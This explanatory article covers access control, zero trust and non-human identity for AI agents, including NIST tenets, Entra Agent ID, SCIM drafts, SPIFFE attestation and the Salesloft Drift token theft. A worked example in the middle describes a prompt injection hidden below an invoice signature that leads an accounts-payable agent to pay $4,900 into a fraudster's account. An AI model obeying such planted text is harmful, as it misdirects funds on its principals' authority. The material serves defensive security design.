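# Non-human identity and zero trust for AI agents: what security frameworks cover and what they leave out

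## How access control and zero trust work

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what with which data, devices and programs. Organisations practise it through identity and access management (IAM), the policies and systems that create identities, check credentials and decide what each identity may do. IAM was developed for employees and for software that behaves the same way each time it runs. Companies are now extending it to AI agents, software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A common approach gives the agent a non-human identity (an account, key, token or certificate that software, rather than a person, uses to gain access) and checks its requests under zero trust, a security design in which a request's network location is never a reason to trust it. It remains an open question whether a new category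 of identity changes what a permission allows or only makes the record of who used it more exact.

### Identity, authentication and authorization

Suppose a finance employee may release supplier payments of up to $50,000. To release one, she first identifies herself by entering a user name. The system then authenticates her, meaning it checks that she is the person the name belongs to, perhaps with a password and a code sent to her phone. The next step is authorization, the decision whether an authenticated party may perform a given action on a given resource, in this case whether she may release that particular payment.

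The two checks, authentication and authorization, can fail separately. If a thief has her password and her phone, authentication fails, and authorization works as designed but gives the thief her permissions. If an administrator mistypes her limit as $500,000, authentication still works, but the system enforces the wrong limit.

Security engineers use the word "principal" for any party, human or software, that a system recognises and can grant permissions to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance supplies much of the field's vocabulary, usually calls the principal making a request the "subject". Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define NIST's terms for federal agencies in its *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, which covers attribute-based access control (ABAC). They write that people mostly assume the subject is human, but that a service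 or application can also be one, in which case it should be acting for a person or organisation with the authority to perform the operation.

An access decision can then be written as a function of four inputs:

decision = f(subject, action, resource, context), with the value *permit* or *deny*

Context means the circumstances a system can detect at the moment of the request, such as the time, the requester's location or the current threat level. Systems differ in how they compute f. The oldest common method attaches an access control list to each resource, naming the identities that may use it and what each may do. The system permits a request if the list allows that subject to take that action, so whoever adds an identity to the list must judge beforehand what access it should have.

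In role-based access control, an administrator assigns each person a role, such as manager or analyst, and each role carries a set of permissions. This makes access much easier to manage in a large organisation, but it works poorly when access depends on other conditions. For example, a hospital may want staff to open medical records only from certain locations and only after recent privacy training. If it relies on roles alone, it needs a separate role for every combination of job, location and training status, a problem the NIST guide calls "role explosion".

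Attribute-based control evaluates a rule over the properties of the subject, the resource and the context. In NIST's hospital example, every nurse practitioner in cardiology may view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse gains access as soon as the hospital records her job and department, and nobody has to touch the rule. Access lists and roles turn out to be special cases, in which the only attribute that counts is the person's identity or role. For the invented company, the rule might read:

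permit if subject.department = finance, and action = release, and payment.amount ≤ subject.limit, and context.time falls within business hours

The amount is an attribute of the payment because actions have no attributes of their own in NIST's scheme. As with any such function, the rule's answer cannot depend on a circumstance missing from its inputs. The machine-readable rule is a translation of the company's actual policy, which is presumably something like "pay suppliers what we owe them". Hu and colleagues warn that policies in ordinary language may be ambiguous and hard to turn into rules a machine can enforce.

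### The life of an account, and least privilege

Permissions attach to accounts, and NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the website STIGViewer republishes, covers accounts from creation to removal. Under the control *Account Management*, an organisation defines which types of account it allows, assigns people to manage them, and requires approval before anyone creates one. It creates, enables, modifies, disables and removes accounts according to its own stated rules, and monitors their use.

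Access control tends to go wrong when access should be removed. If the finance employee moves to procurement, her new manager will ask for the access she now needs. Her old access inconveniences nobody, so it may well stay. Access lists are especially prone to this because a person stays on the list until the resource's owner revisits the decision. The NIST guide describes the result as "users accumulating privileges".

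This violates the principle of least privilege, under which a party should hold only the permissions its task needs. The official wording in STIGViewer's *Least Privilege* extends the principle beyond people to "processes acting on behalf of users". More recent NIST guidance adds a time limit. *Architecture and Builds*, a chapter of NIST's practical guide to zero trust, describes "just-enough and just-in-time" access rights, which the subject receives when the task requires them and loses afterwards. Applying the principle requires knowing what the task needs. For a payroll program that runs the same steps every month, an engineer can find out by reading the code.

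### From trusted networks to zero trust

For a long time, organisations put most of their security effort into the network perimeter. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and a user who had logged in on the inside could reach many resources. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST publication that gives the standard account of zero trust, compares this to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted.

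The weakness of a perimeter is that an intruder who gets past it can move from system to system with little to stop them. Security engineers call this lateral movement. The perimeter had also become hard to locate because employees worked from home, brought their own devices, and used applications that ran in other companies' data centres.

The idea of not relying on a network perimeter is older than the term "zero trust". The US Department of Defense had worked on a design called "black core", which moved the emphasis from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised "de-perimeterization", and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised".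 In practice, that means checking access as close as possible to the resource being protected. Their publication is still the basis for later guidance, including the US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026).

Rose and colleagues list seven tenets, which they describe as an ideal that a given organisation may not fully reach:

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources.
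2. Network location alone earns no trust. A request from inside the company's own network has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside, and the organisation secures all communication.
3. The organisation grants access to individual resources session by session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Access to one resource does not automatically open another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It takes in the identity of the requester and the state of the device and software, and it may take in behaviour and surroundings as well.
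5. The organisation monitors the security of all the devices and other assets it owns or is associated with, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and the organisation keeps re-evaluating trust while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, network traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its security.

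Zero trust systems rely heavily on identity, but they also check other factors. For example, they can refuse access to someone who enters the correct password on a laptop with a known, unpatched security flaw.

### One request, step by step

The two main components are the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point.

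Suppose the finance employee opens the payment system on her company laptop. NIST breaks the start of such a session into five steps. Her request reaches the enforcement point with her identity and credentials. The enforcement point forwards these to the policy engine. The engine authenticates her, looks up what she may do, and gathers any other information the policy requires, such as the condition of the laptop or recent reports of attacks. It sends its decision to the enforcement point. If access is approved, the enforcement point sets up a session between her and the payment system.

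The checks continue while she works. The enforcement point monitors what she sends to the payment system and passes it to the decision point, which also receives updates from the company's other security systems. From time to time, she has to prove her identity again and her laptop has to pass another security check. The decision point can let the session continue, restrict it or end it.

NIST concedes that practice falls short of this ideal. Having the decision point judge every request in real time may take too many resources, so in most cases the enforcement point would work from a stored set of rules about which requests to allow, perhaps with further rules on when to demand extra checks. An enforcement point in the middle of an encrypted connection also cannot read the messages it is supposed to check, so engineers have to place it at one end or send it a readable copy. How much of each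 request a real installation examines therefore depends on how its owner built it. NIST has tried the designs out with commercial products, and *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) documents 19 example systems that NIST built with 24 collaborators.

The procedure by which the policy engine reaches its answer is what Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm. It can work from criteria, in which case the subject must meet every condition set for the resource. Or it can compute a score. Each source of information contributes a value *x*, the organisation gives each source a weight *w*, and the engine permits the request if the combined score exceeds a threshold *θ* set for that resource. In the simplest version that is:

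permit if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

A low score need not mean outright refusal. The engine might let someone read a file but not change it.

Trust algorithms also differ in whether they consider a subject's recent history. An algorithm that evaluates each request in isolation is faster, but it can miss an attacker who stays within what the account's role allows. A contextual algorithm also takes past behaviour into account. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records in a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is permissible on its own, so the problem shows only in the count. In another example, an accountant who works office hours tries to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognised location, and the system may require stronger proof of identity. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual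 algorithms where an organisation's equipment allows them, but note that constant demands for proof would make a system tiresome to use.

On paper, the context NIST describes also includes whether a request is "warranted" and consistent with the organisation's business process logic. This is much harder to supply to a machine than a time or location, because it depends on why someone is making the request.

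### AI agents and prompt injection

The subject in this procedure can be an AI agent, since Rose and colleagues explicitly count applications and other non-human entities as subjects. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, similarly says that under existing login and permission standards, an agent that calls outside services is acting as a client application, so the same principles apply to it as to other clients.

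An agent differs from an ordinary script in how it arrives at its requests. A programmer writes a script's sequence of actions in advance, including any branches. A script for paying invoices might open a mailbox, copy the invoice number, find the matching order and queue the payment, in that order every time. An agent receives a goal and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to do things like send an email or search a database. Its language model picks a tool, reads the result, and picks again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) draws the same distinction between conventional systems, whose call graphs are fixed in code, and agents, which assemble their control flow as they run.

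Different ways of reaching the same goal can require different permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to another party's hosted service. The user asked only for a report, and permission to read the records does not settle whether the assistant may send them elsewhere. This makes least privilege harder to apply, because nobody can tell in advance exactly which permissions the task will need.

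Instructions to agents are also less precise. South notes that a button click clearly records what the user wanted, while someone using an agent may just forward a long email thread with a line of instruction at the top. The agent then has to work out what it is authorized to do from text that wasn't written to authorize anything.

That looseness leaves an opening for prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads, such as an email, web page or shared document, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Conventional software keeps its control logic separate from untrusted data, so an invoice cannot rewrite the program that processes it. Zhou and Zhang explain that an agent's model works from natural-language context that mixes instructions with outside observations. They argue that a retrieved document may legitimately supply facts for a decision but should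 not gain authority just by entering the agent's context.

### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose the same company now gives its finance employee an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, looks up contracts in the company's database, and may release payments of up to $5,000 each on her behalf. Her own limit is still $50,000.

In an ordinary case, a supplier emails an invoice for $3,200. The agent reads it, finds the contract, checks that the price matches and requests the payment's release. If the price had not matched, the agent might have searched the mailbox for a later amendment, written to the supplier or asked the employee, and no programmer specified which. The payment system's decision about the request has the usual form. The subject is the agent, the action is release, the resource is a payment of $3,200, and the context is a weekday morning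 on a company server. The system permits this payment but would refuse one of $6,000.

The following week an email arrives with an invoice attached. In a paragraph below the signature, a fraudster claims that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells whoever is processing the message to pay the outstanding $4,900 today. If the agent follows the instruction, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Its request has a valid credential, comes from the usual server, and is for a permitted action and an amount below the agent's limit. A rule that checks only those things will permit the payment. A rule that also compared the destination account with the one in the contract would stop it, but only if the company had written that rule and given the decision point access to the contracts.

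## What counts as a non-human identity, and where AI agents fit

The accounts-payable agent needs an identity before the payment system can decide on its request. Companies can choose from several kinds, all of which existed before AI agents.

### The older kinds

| Kind | What it represents | How long it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | An account that a program, not a person, logs in under | Until someone disables it, often years |
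| API key | A secret string for an application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs use a service; any program that presents the key gets the access that goes with it | Until someone revokes it, unless the issuer set an expiry date |
| OAuth application | A program's registration with a login service, which can then issue it tokens for other services under the OAuth standard, either in its own right or for a user | The registration lasts until someone removes it; access tokens typically expire within hours |
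| Machine certificate | A signed file that ties the name of a server or device to a cryptographic key | Until the expiry date written in it, from days to years |
| Workload identity | One running copy of a program, which receives a cryptographic credential after automated checks | Usually minutes or hours |

A service account is a principal and an API key is a credential that a program presents to gain access, but people in the industry call both non-human identities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists bots, API keys, service accounts, OAuth tokens and secrets together in *The State of Non-Human Identity Security* (2024). A payroll program with one service account, a password and a spare key therefore has one identity if only principals are counted, and three if credentials are counted too.

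### Four levels of identity in one agent

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) divide non-human identity into model, agent, workload and delegated identity. They argue that people who treat these as the same thing end up solving the wrong problem. All four apply to the accounts-payable agent.

The agent's model is the trained language model, which keeps the same identity wherever it runs until someone retrains it. The company probably rents the model from a developer that rents it to many others, so the model's identity cannot single out this agent. Developers describe their models in documents called model cards, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card offers no cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one it describes.

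An agent's identity comes from the configuration around the model: the system prompt (its standing instructions), the tools it can call and the credentials it holds. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level, because an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without changing the model. They describe agent identity as lasting for a session or task. That fits a temporary helper better than an accounts-payable agent, which a company presumably keeps for months.

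A workload identity belongs to a particular process running on a server. The same configuration may run as thousands of copies, and a system such as SPIFFE can issue each copy a short-lived credential. The credential proves that the expected process is making the request, but it does not guarantee what the process will do next.

Delegated identity is the authority that the agent holds for someone else, here the finance employee's permission to release payments of up to $5,000. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that it is a different sort of item from the other three, since a model, an agent or a workload can each hold delegated authority.

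When the fraudulent invoice arrives, nothing is wrong at any of the four levels. The company is using the model it chose, the stored configuration is the approved one, the right process is running, and the employee's grant is valid. Otsuka and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, an agent can authenticate correctly and exceed its mandate immediately afterward.

### The case for an ordinary service account

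The Cloud Security Alliance sees AI as magnifying the existing risks of non-human identities rather than introducing an entirely new kind of identity. In its survey for *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), most IT and security professionals counted service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots as AI identities. A good practical argument for this view is that an access decision needs a principal with permissions, and a service account already is one. A company can give that account a $5,000 limit without creating a new type of identity.

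Microsoft advises against using service principals, its usual identity for software, for AI agents. A service principal is the account under which an application acts in a company's directory, and Microsoft designed it for applications with a known owner and a long, stable life. An agent may exist for a few minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. An office worker can also create an agent in a low-code tool without programming.

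Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that designers must build identity for agents from first principles, because an agent can behave differently on the same input, anyone with the files can copy it, and by default it has no lasting memory. But they are comparing agents with human beings. A payroll program is also easy to copy and has no body, and companies have given such programs accounts for decades. The real difference between agents and older software is that agents behave unpredictably, which mostly affects which permissions are safe to grant. Employees are unpredictable too, and companies deal with that through spending limits, training and the possibility of dismissal. Of these, only spending limits are easy to apply to an agent.

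Companies with commercial interests in the debate have funded some of the research. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing non-human identities, paid for the report that finds no new paradigm. Token Security paid for another Cloud Security Alliance survey, and its chief executive called agents "a new type of identity" in the announcement.

The positions differ little technically. Microsoft implements its agent identity as a service principal with an "agent" subtype. Compass Security, an outside security firm, describes it in *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) as agent-specific objects and relationships added to the existing infrastructure. Most of what the new category adds concerns how people manage these accounts.

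### Registries, owners and SCIM

When a company hires an employee, the personnel department tells IT, which creates the person's accounts and closes them when the person leaves. AI agents have no hiring or departure to prompt these steps, so somebody has to decide when to open and close their accounts. A company needs a registry that lists its agents and the purpose of each, a human owner who answers for each one, a way to create their accounts in the services they use, a periodic review, and a procedure for removal.

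Companies already automate account creation with the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a protocol for sending account records from one system to another. When a company hires someone, its directory can send each cloud service a record with the person's name, job title and email address, and can later update or remove that record.

*AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matching record for agents. The record must contain a display name, a unique identifier and a flag for whether the agent is active. A description and a list of owners are optional, and an owner may be a person, a group or another agent. A valid record therefore need not name a human. Their example, a record of an agent for tour guides, lists no owner.

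The proposed record also has no field for the agent's model, prompt or tools, although others may write extensions. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) suggests adding more detailed lifecycle states, a classification of the agent's autonomy, and a period during which it may operate. None of this is a standard yet. The proposal by Wahl and colleagues is an individual draft whose June version expires on 7 December 2026. An earlier draft, Abbey and Cohen's *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (2025), lapsed in April.

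### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Products have moved faster than the standards. Microsoft has made Entra Agent ID generally available in Entra, the directory where many companies keep their employees' accounts. An administrator creates agent identities from a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent. Permissions can be set on the individual identity or come from the blueprint. Only the blueprint holds credentials, so an agent identity has no password or key of its own. If an agent needs something that only users can have, such as a mailbox, the administrator can pair its identity with a special user account.

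This arrangement makes it easy to manage many agents at once. For example, disabling a blueprint blocks every agent made from it. But anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials can also affect all of those agents, so Microsoft recommends a separate blueprint for each trust boundary, meaning each group of systems that a single break-in would probably compromise together.

Microsoft requires each agent identity to have a sponsor from creation. The sponsor is a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose, and can disable the agent but cannot change its technical settings. The technical work belongs to an owner, which is optional and may be another piece of software. If the sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes to that person's manager.

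An agent can receive access through an "access package", a bundle of permissions that can have an end date. Before that date, the sponsor gets a notice and can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, Microsoft ends the agent's access, whereas employees usually keep theirs when nobody acts. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the product's documentation, also lists a default policy for inactive agents and lifecycle policies that are in preview. Microsoft leaves some other checks to the customer. In its best practices, it suggests that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that an agent is still needed, and that the company search each quarter for agents with no sponsor or no recent activity.

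The new category does change some permissions. *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) lists powerful permissions that Microsoft blocks for agents, including the right to modify every application in the directory. An administrator who tries to grant one gets an error. A company can also write access policies that cover all its agents. In the decision function, "is an agent" becomes one more attribute of the subject. These controls keep the accounts-payable agent away from the most dangerous administrative functions, but they don't prevent it from sending a $4,900 payment to the wrong bank account.

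Microsoft says in its answers to common questions that audit logs do not separate agents from other identities by default, although its planning guide promises agents explicit entries in the sign-in and audit logs. Actions by an agent identity appear under service principals, and those by an agent's user account appear under users, so an investigator has to look up the identifier or match the entry against the sign-in logs. Removal is also partly manual, because when an administrator deletes an agent identity, its user account can no longer log in but stays in the directory until someone deletes it separately.

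### How far practice lags

The Cloud Security Alliance ran an online survey in August and September 2025 and received 383 responses from IT and security professionals. Oasis sponsored the survey and helped write the questions. According to the alliance's announcement, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), 92% were not confident that their older IAM systems could manage the risks of AI and non-human identities, and 78% of organisations had no documented, formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities.

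Only 14% had fully automated that process, while 27% did it entirely by hand. More than 16% did not track the creation of new AI identities. After a possible leak, 24% needed more than a day to replace or revoke a credential.

The 92% figure probably sounds worse than it is. The alliance reports that 12% of organisations were highly confident of preventing attacks through non-human identities, and that even fewer were highly confident in their older IAM systems. This suggests the 92% includes respondents who were moderately confident. The answers also cover much more than agents, since most respondents counted ordinary service accounts and API keys as AI identities.

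The problem also predates agents. In June 2024 the alliance surveyed 818 professionals for Astrix, another company in this market. The resulting *State of Non-Human Identity Security Survey Report* says 15% were highly confident of preventing such attacks, compared with 12% in the later survey. Because the two surveys had different samples and sponsors, this gap is weak evidence of a change.

Surveys specifically about agents show similar results. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 67% of organisations used agents to automate tasks, based on the alliance's January 2026 survey of 228 professionals. Responsibility for the agents' logins and access was scattered. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026) reports that only 18% of security leaders were highly confident that their IAM could manage agent identities, in a survey commissioned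 by the identity company Strata. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

Nearly all these numbers come from surveys paid for by companies that sell products to address the problem, and high confidence is a demanding standard for any security system. The answers about procedures are more informative than those about confidence, because respondents can be wrong about how safe their company is but will usually know whether it has a written policy.

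### Counting machine identities

Companies selling identity products often quote the ratio of machine to human identities. Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026) puts it at 109 to 1, including AI agents, based on a survey of more than 2,900 cybersecurity decision-makers. Otsuka and colleagues cite 144 to 1, from an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies. If the ratio counts all 27 million as machine identities, the same companies had about 187,500 human identities.

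The first number comes from asking people about their organisations, and the second from examining identities directly. Different samples would produce different ratios even if the definitions were identical, which is unlikely. The accounts-payable agent could count once, as an agent, or five times, if the company gives it an agent identity, a user account, a certificate and two API keys. The total also depends on when and how long you count. If a workflow creates 1,000 temporary agents a day and each lasts a minute, a count at noon might include one of them, while a count of everything created that day would include them all.

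Neither ratio gives the number of AI agents. A high ratio does show that no one can review machine accounts one by one. It is weaker evidence that machines are the riskier group, since 96% of respondents in the same Palo Alto Networks survey reported that human identities had access far beyond what their roles required.

### Ten-second agents and shared models

Suppose the accounts-payable agent receives a 300-page contract and starts a helper agent, which finds the clause on prices and shuts down after ten seconds. In Entra, the main agent can create a temporary identity for the helper with permissions from the blueprint, then delete it at the end of the session so that nobody can use it afterwards. But Microsoft warns that creating identities on the fly adds an unpredictable delay. That delay could take up much of the helper's ten seconds. Requests in quick succession can also fail because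 the directory cannot yet find an object it has just created.

For large numbers of short-lived agents, Microsoft recommends a shared identity, with the application tracking which session did what. The helpers then become indistinguishable in the directory. If they share the main agent's identity, they also get its permission to release payments, which they don't need for reading contracts. The company could instead create one permanent "contract reader" identity for all the helpers and allow it only to read contracts. The helpers would still be indistinguishable in the directory, but each would have only the access it needed.

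The opposite case is one model doing two jobs. Suppose the company uses the same language model for accounts payable and for a public chatbot that answers suppliers' questions. If the company attached permissions to the model, the chatbot could release payments. Microsoft's default is one identity for each "logical agent", which roughly means each role. Ten copies of the accounts-payable agent running at the end of the month can share an identity, while the chatbot gets its own.

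That works only if a separate agent does each job. If one agent does both, its identity needs the permissions for both, and a supplier's chat message reaches an agent that can use the payment tool. An administrator can define separate roles, but the software has to keep them separate too.

### When an agent changes

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, any change to an agent's configuration, even a single edit to the prompt, creates a new version, but the agent keeps the same identity and web address. By default, Microsoft immediately sends all traffic to the newest version, though a developer can hold an agent at a chosen version. An administrator who approved an accounts-payable agent in March may therefore find that by June the same identity, with the same permissions, belongs to an agent with a different prompt, tools and model.

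An agent can also get a new identity without any change to its configuration. Agents created before a recent redesign of Foundry shared one identity per project, and there is currently no way to give an existing agent its own. According to Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience*, the developer has to create a new agent from the same instructions, tools and model settings. The directory treats this as a different agent with a new identity, so an administrator has to assign its permissions again.

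In both cases, an agent's identity is tied to a directory entry, and an administrator can learn little from that entry about how the agent will behave. A stable identity is sensible for accountability, because if the agent's name changed with every prompt edit, nobody could follow its history and every system that uses the name would need updating. It works less well for permissions, because the administrator judged a particular configuration to be safe, and the permission remains after that configuration is gone.

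Otsuka and colleagues describe one alternative, a framework that puts a digital fingerprint of the model and the software version into the agent's identity document. Any change to the model then invalidates the identity. This closes the gap, but it is burdensome if the company changes models often. It may not be possible for a model that the company rents, since the fingerprint requires access to the model's parameters. A change to the prompt would also go undetected unless the fingerprint included the prompt.

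A company could instead keep the identity stable and require a new review when the changes are large. Adding a payment tool would require one, but correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would not. Companies already do this with employees. Someone who moves to another department keeps her user name, but the company is supposed to review her permissions. For an agent, the development platform would have to signal that a review is needed. The SCIM proposal would not pass that signal to outside services, because its basic record contains no version number.

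### An agent under an employee's login

The finance employee might install an agent on her laptop without registering it, and let it work in a browser where she has already logged in. Software is now using her login to gain access, so by the usual definition the login has become a non-human identity, but the directory still lists it as hers.

This is apparently common. The Cloud Security Alliance titled its announcement of the January 2026 survey of 228 professionals *More Than Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*. The identity company Aembit paid for the survey, and its chief executive complained in the announcement that agents were inheriting human permissions and working under shared accounts.

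A registry does not help with an agent that nobody registered. Such an agent has no sponsor and no expiry date on its access. If it uses the employee's own login, the payment system identifies it as the employee, so rules written for agents do not apply. The registered agent could release at most $5,000 at a time, so the fraudster asked for $4,900. An agent using the employee's login has her limit of $50,000.

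## How an agent proves which agent it is

A registry entry shows the payment system that the accounts-payable agent exists. When a request arrives in that agent's name, the payment system still has to check that the agent sent it, not someone who copied the agent's credentials. The reliability of that check depends largely on whether the credential is a bearer secret.

### Bearer secrets and proof of possession

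A bearer secret works for whoever holds it. API keys are the simplest example. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* points out that these keys don't prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. API keys remain popular because a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. OAuth access tokens are usually bearer secrets too, but they expire sooner and can carry limits on their use.

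The alternative is proof of possession. The agent holds a private key that it never sends to anyone, and its credential contains the matching public key, signed by the issuer. To authenticate, the agent signs a message *m* with its private key *sk*, and the service checks the signature *σ* with the public key *pk*:

σ = Sign(sk, m)

accept if Verify(pk, m, σ) = true, the credential is valid, and m is fresh

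Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible. The message includes a value such as the current time or a random number, so a copied signature soon stops working. A thief who intercepts the credential and one signed message might be able to replay that message for a few minutes, but cannot sign a new one.

This protection depends on how the private key is stored. If the key is in a file beside the credential, an intruder can probably copy both. A security chip can hold a key that never leaves the chip. An intruder who controls the server may still be able to use the chip to sign data, but only while they control that server.

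### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft sells sales software, including Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for connecting to other services its customers use, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records.

According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen Drift's tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the intruders used the tokens to take large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. Google's investigators said the thefts did not involve any flaw in Salesforce's platform.

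On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. It did not say that anyone had stolen them. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August, and told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens, and the security company Wiz (2025) advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift.

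The chatbot's AI apparently played no part in this. The same thing could have happened to a calendar application, so the case is evidence about stored credentials and only weak evidence about how agents behave. It still matters for companies that connect agents to many services, because a thief who breaches whoever stores the tokens can reach all of those services.

Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough, because the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Proof of possession might have stopped the thieves, but only if they could not also copy the private keys, which Salesloft would presumably have kept on its own systems.

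### Attestation with SPIFFE and SPIRE

A newly started program has no credential. If an engineer puts a password in the program's files so that it can fetch a credential, that password is another long-lived secret that someone could steal. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, avoids this through attestation, in which the computer and its operating system supply evidence about the program.

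SPIRE is the best-known software that implements SPIFFE. It consists of a central server and a small local program on each machine. SPIRE's developers call the local program an agent, though it has nothing to do with AI. Suppose the company runs its accounts-payable agent on a rented cloud machine, inside a container, which is a package of software with its own files. SPIRE would then identify it as follows:

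1. An administrator registers the name "finance/accounts-payable" and the conditions for using it. For example, the program must run on one of the finance department's machines, from a particular container image, under a particular system account.
2. The machine proves which machine it is. SPIRE's local program sends the central server some evidence, such as a document in which the cloud provider has signed the machine's identity. The server checks the evidence and gives the local program its own credential.
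3. The accounts-payable agent asks the local program for an identity over a channel that exists only inside the machine. It does not present a password.
4. The local program asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the channel. It then looks up that process's system account and container image.
5. If these details match the registration, the accounts-payable agent receives an identity document with the registered name, along with a private key.

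The agent's program proves very little by itself, because the operating system and the cloud provider supply the evidence of its identity when the program requests it. An attacker who controls the machine's operating system can make it report false information about the programs running there.

The identity document, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), is usually an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use. In SPIRE it is valid for one hour by default, and the local program obtains a replacement after about half that time. SPIFFE also has a token format, the JWT-SVID, which is valid for five minutes by default in SPIRE. The JWT-SVID is a bearer credential, so using SPIFFE does not guarantee proof of possession.

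Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen certificate, but the certificate still works until it expires. If the administrator deletes the agent's registration, that only prevents renewal. An attacker who could release a $4,900 payment every minute could send $294,000 in an hour. The company should therefore also remove the agent's permission in the payment system, which takes effect the next time that system checks the permission.

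Attestation can also be too coarse. If the accounts-payable agent can write and run code inside its own container, that code may also meet the registered conditions and obtain the same identity. The administrator can prevent this by also registering a fingerprint of the program file, but then has to update it with every new version. If the main agent and a helper agent, such as its contract reader, run in one process, neither the operating system nor SPIRE can tell them apart.

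### Mutual TLS and DPoP

The agent can now present its certificate to the payment system through mutual TLS. This is a form of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in which both sides prove their identity instead of only the server. The payment system presents its certificate, and the agent checks it. The agent then presents its own certificate and signs a record of the exchange so far. The record includes fresh random values from both sides, so a copy of the signature won't work in any other connection. The payment system verifies the signature and the certificate's issuer and expiry date, and reads the agent's name from the certificate.

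Company traffic often passes through gateways and load balancers. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that these devices often end one TLS connection and start another. The payment system then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's, and has to trust the gateway to identify the caller correctly.

One solution is to attach the proof to each message, as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension of OAuth, does. When the agent requests an access token, it sends a proof signed with its private key, and the login service ties the token to a fingerprint of the agent's public key. With every later request, the agent sends the token and a new signed proof that contains the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The service that receives the request rejects the token if a different key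 signed the proof. According to NIST's blog post, DPoP can reduce the risk in many cases of token theft.

DPoP shows only that the caller holds the key tied to the token. Any software can generate a key, so DPoP alone does not establish which program is calling. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it would still be valid if a compromised gateway changed the payment amount from $3,200 to $4,900.

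### WIMSE and the draft agent identity system

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments). It aims to turn the SPIFFE approach into a general standard and to specify how programs present their identities to each other. The group's overview document, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), warns that attackers can steal bearer tokens and reuse them elsewhere, but allows them for older systems that support nothing better.

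*WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey et al., 2026) defines a certificate for mutual TLS and a token for use inside messages. The token contains the program's name, its public key and an expiry time, which in the paper's example is one hour after issue. A program may not use the token as a bearer secret, so it must also prove that it holds the matching private key. Each proof should typically last only minutes. One way to provide it is to sign parts of the web request, including a digest of its contents. If a gateway then changed the payment amount, the signature would no longer match.

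Campbell and colleagues do not rely on canceling tokens early. They also note that if several copies of a program share a name, the name alone cannot distinguish them in a log. A token can carry a unique number, which would help an investigator tell apart the ten month-end copies of the accounts-payable agent, but the number is optional.

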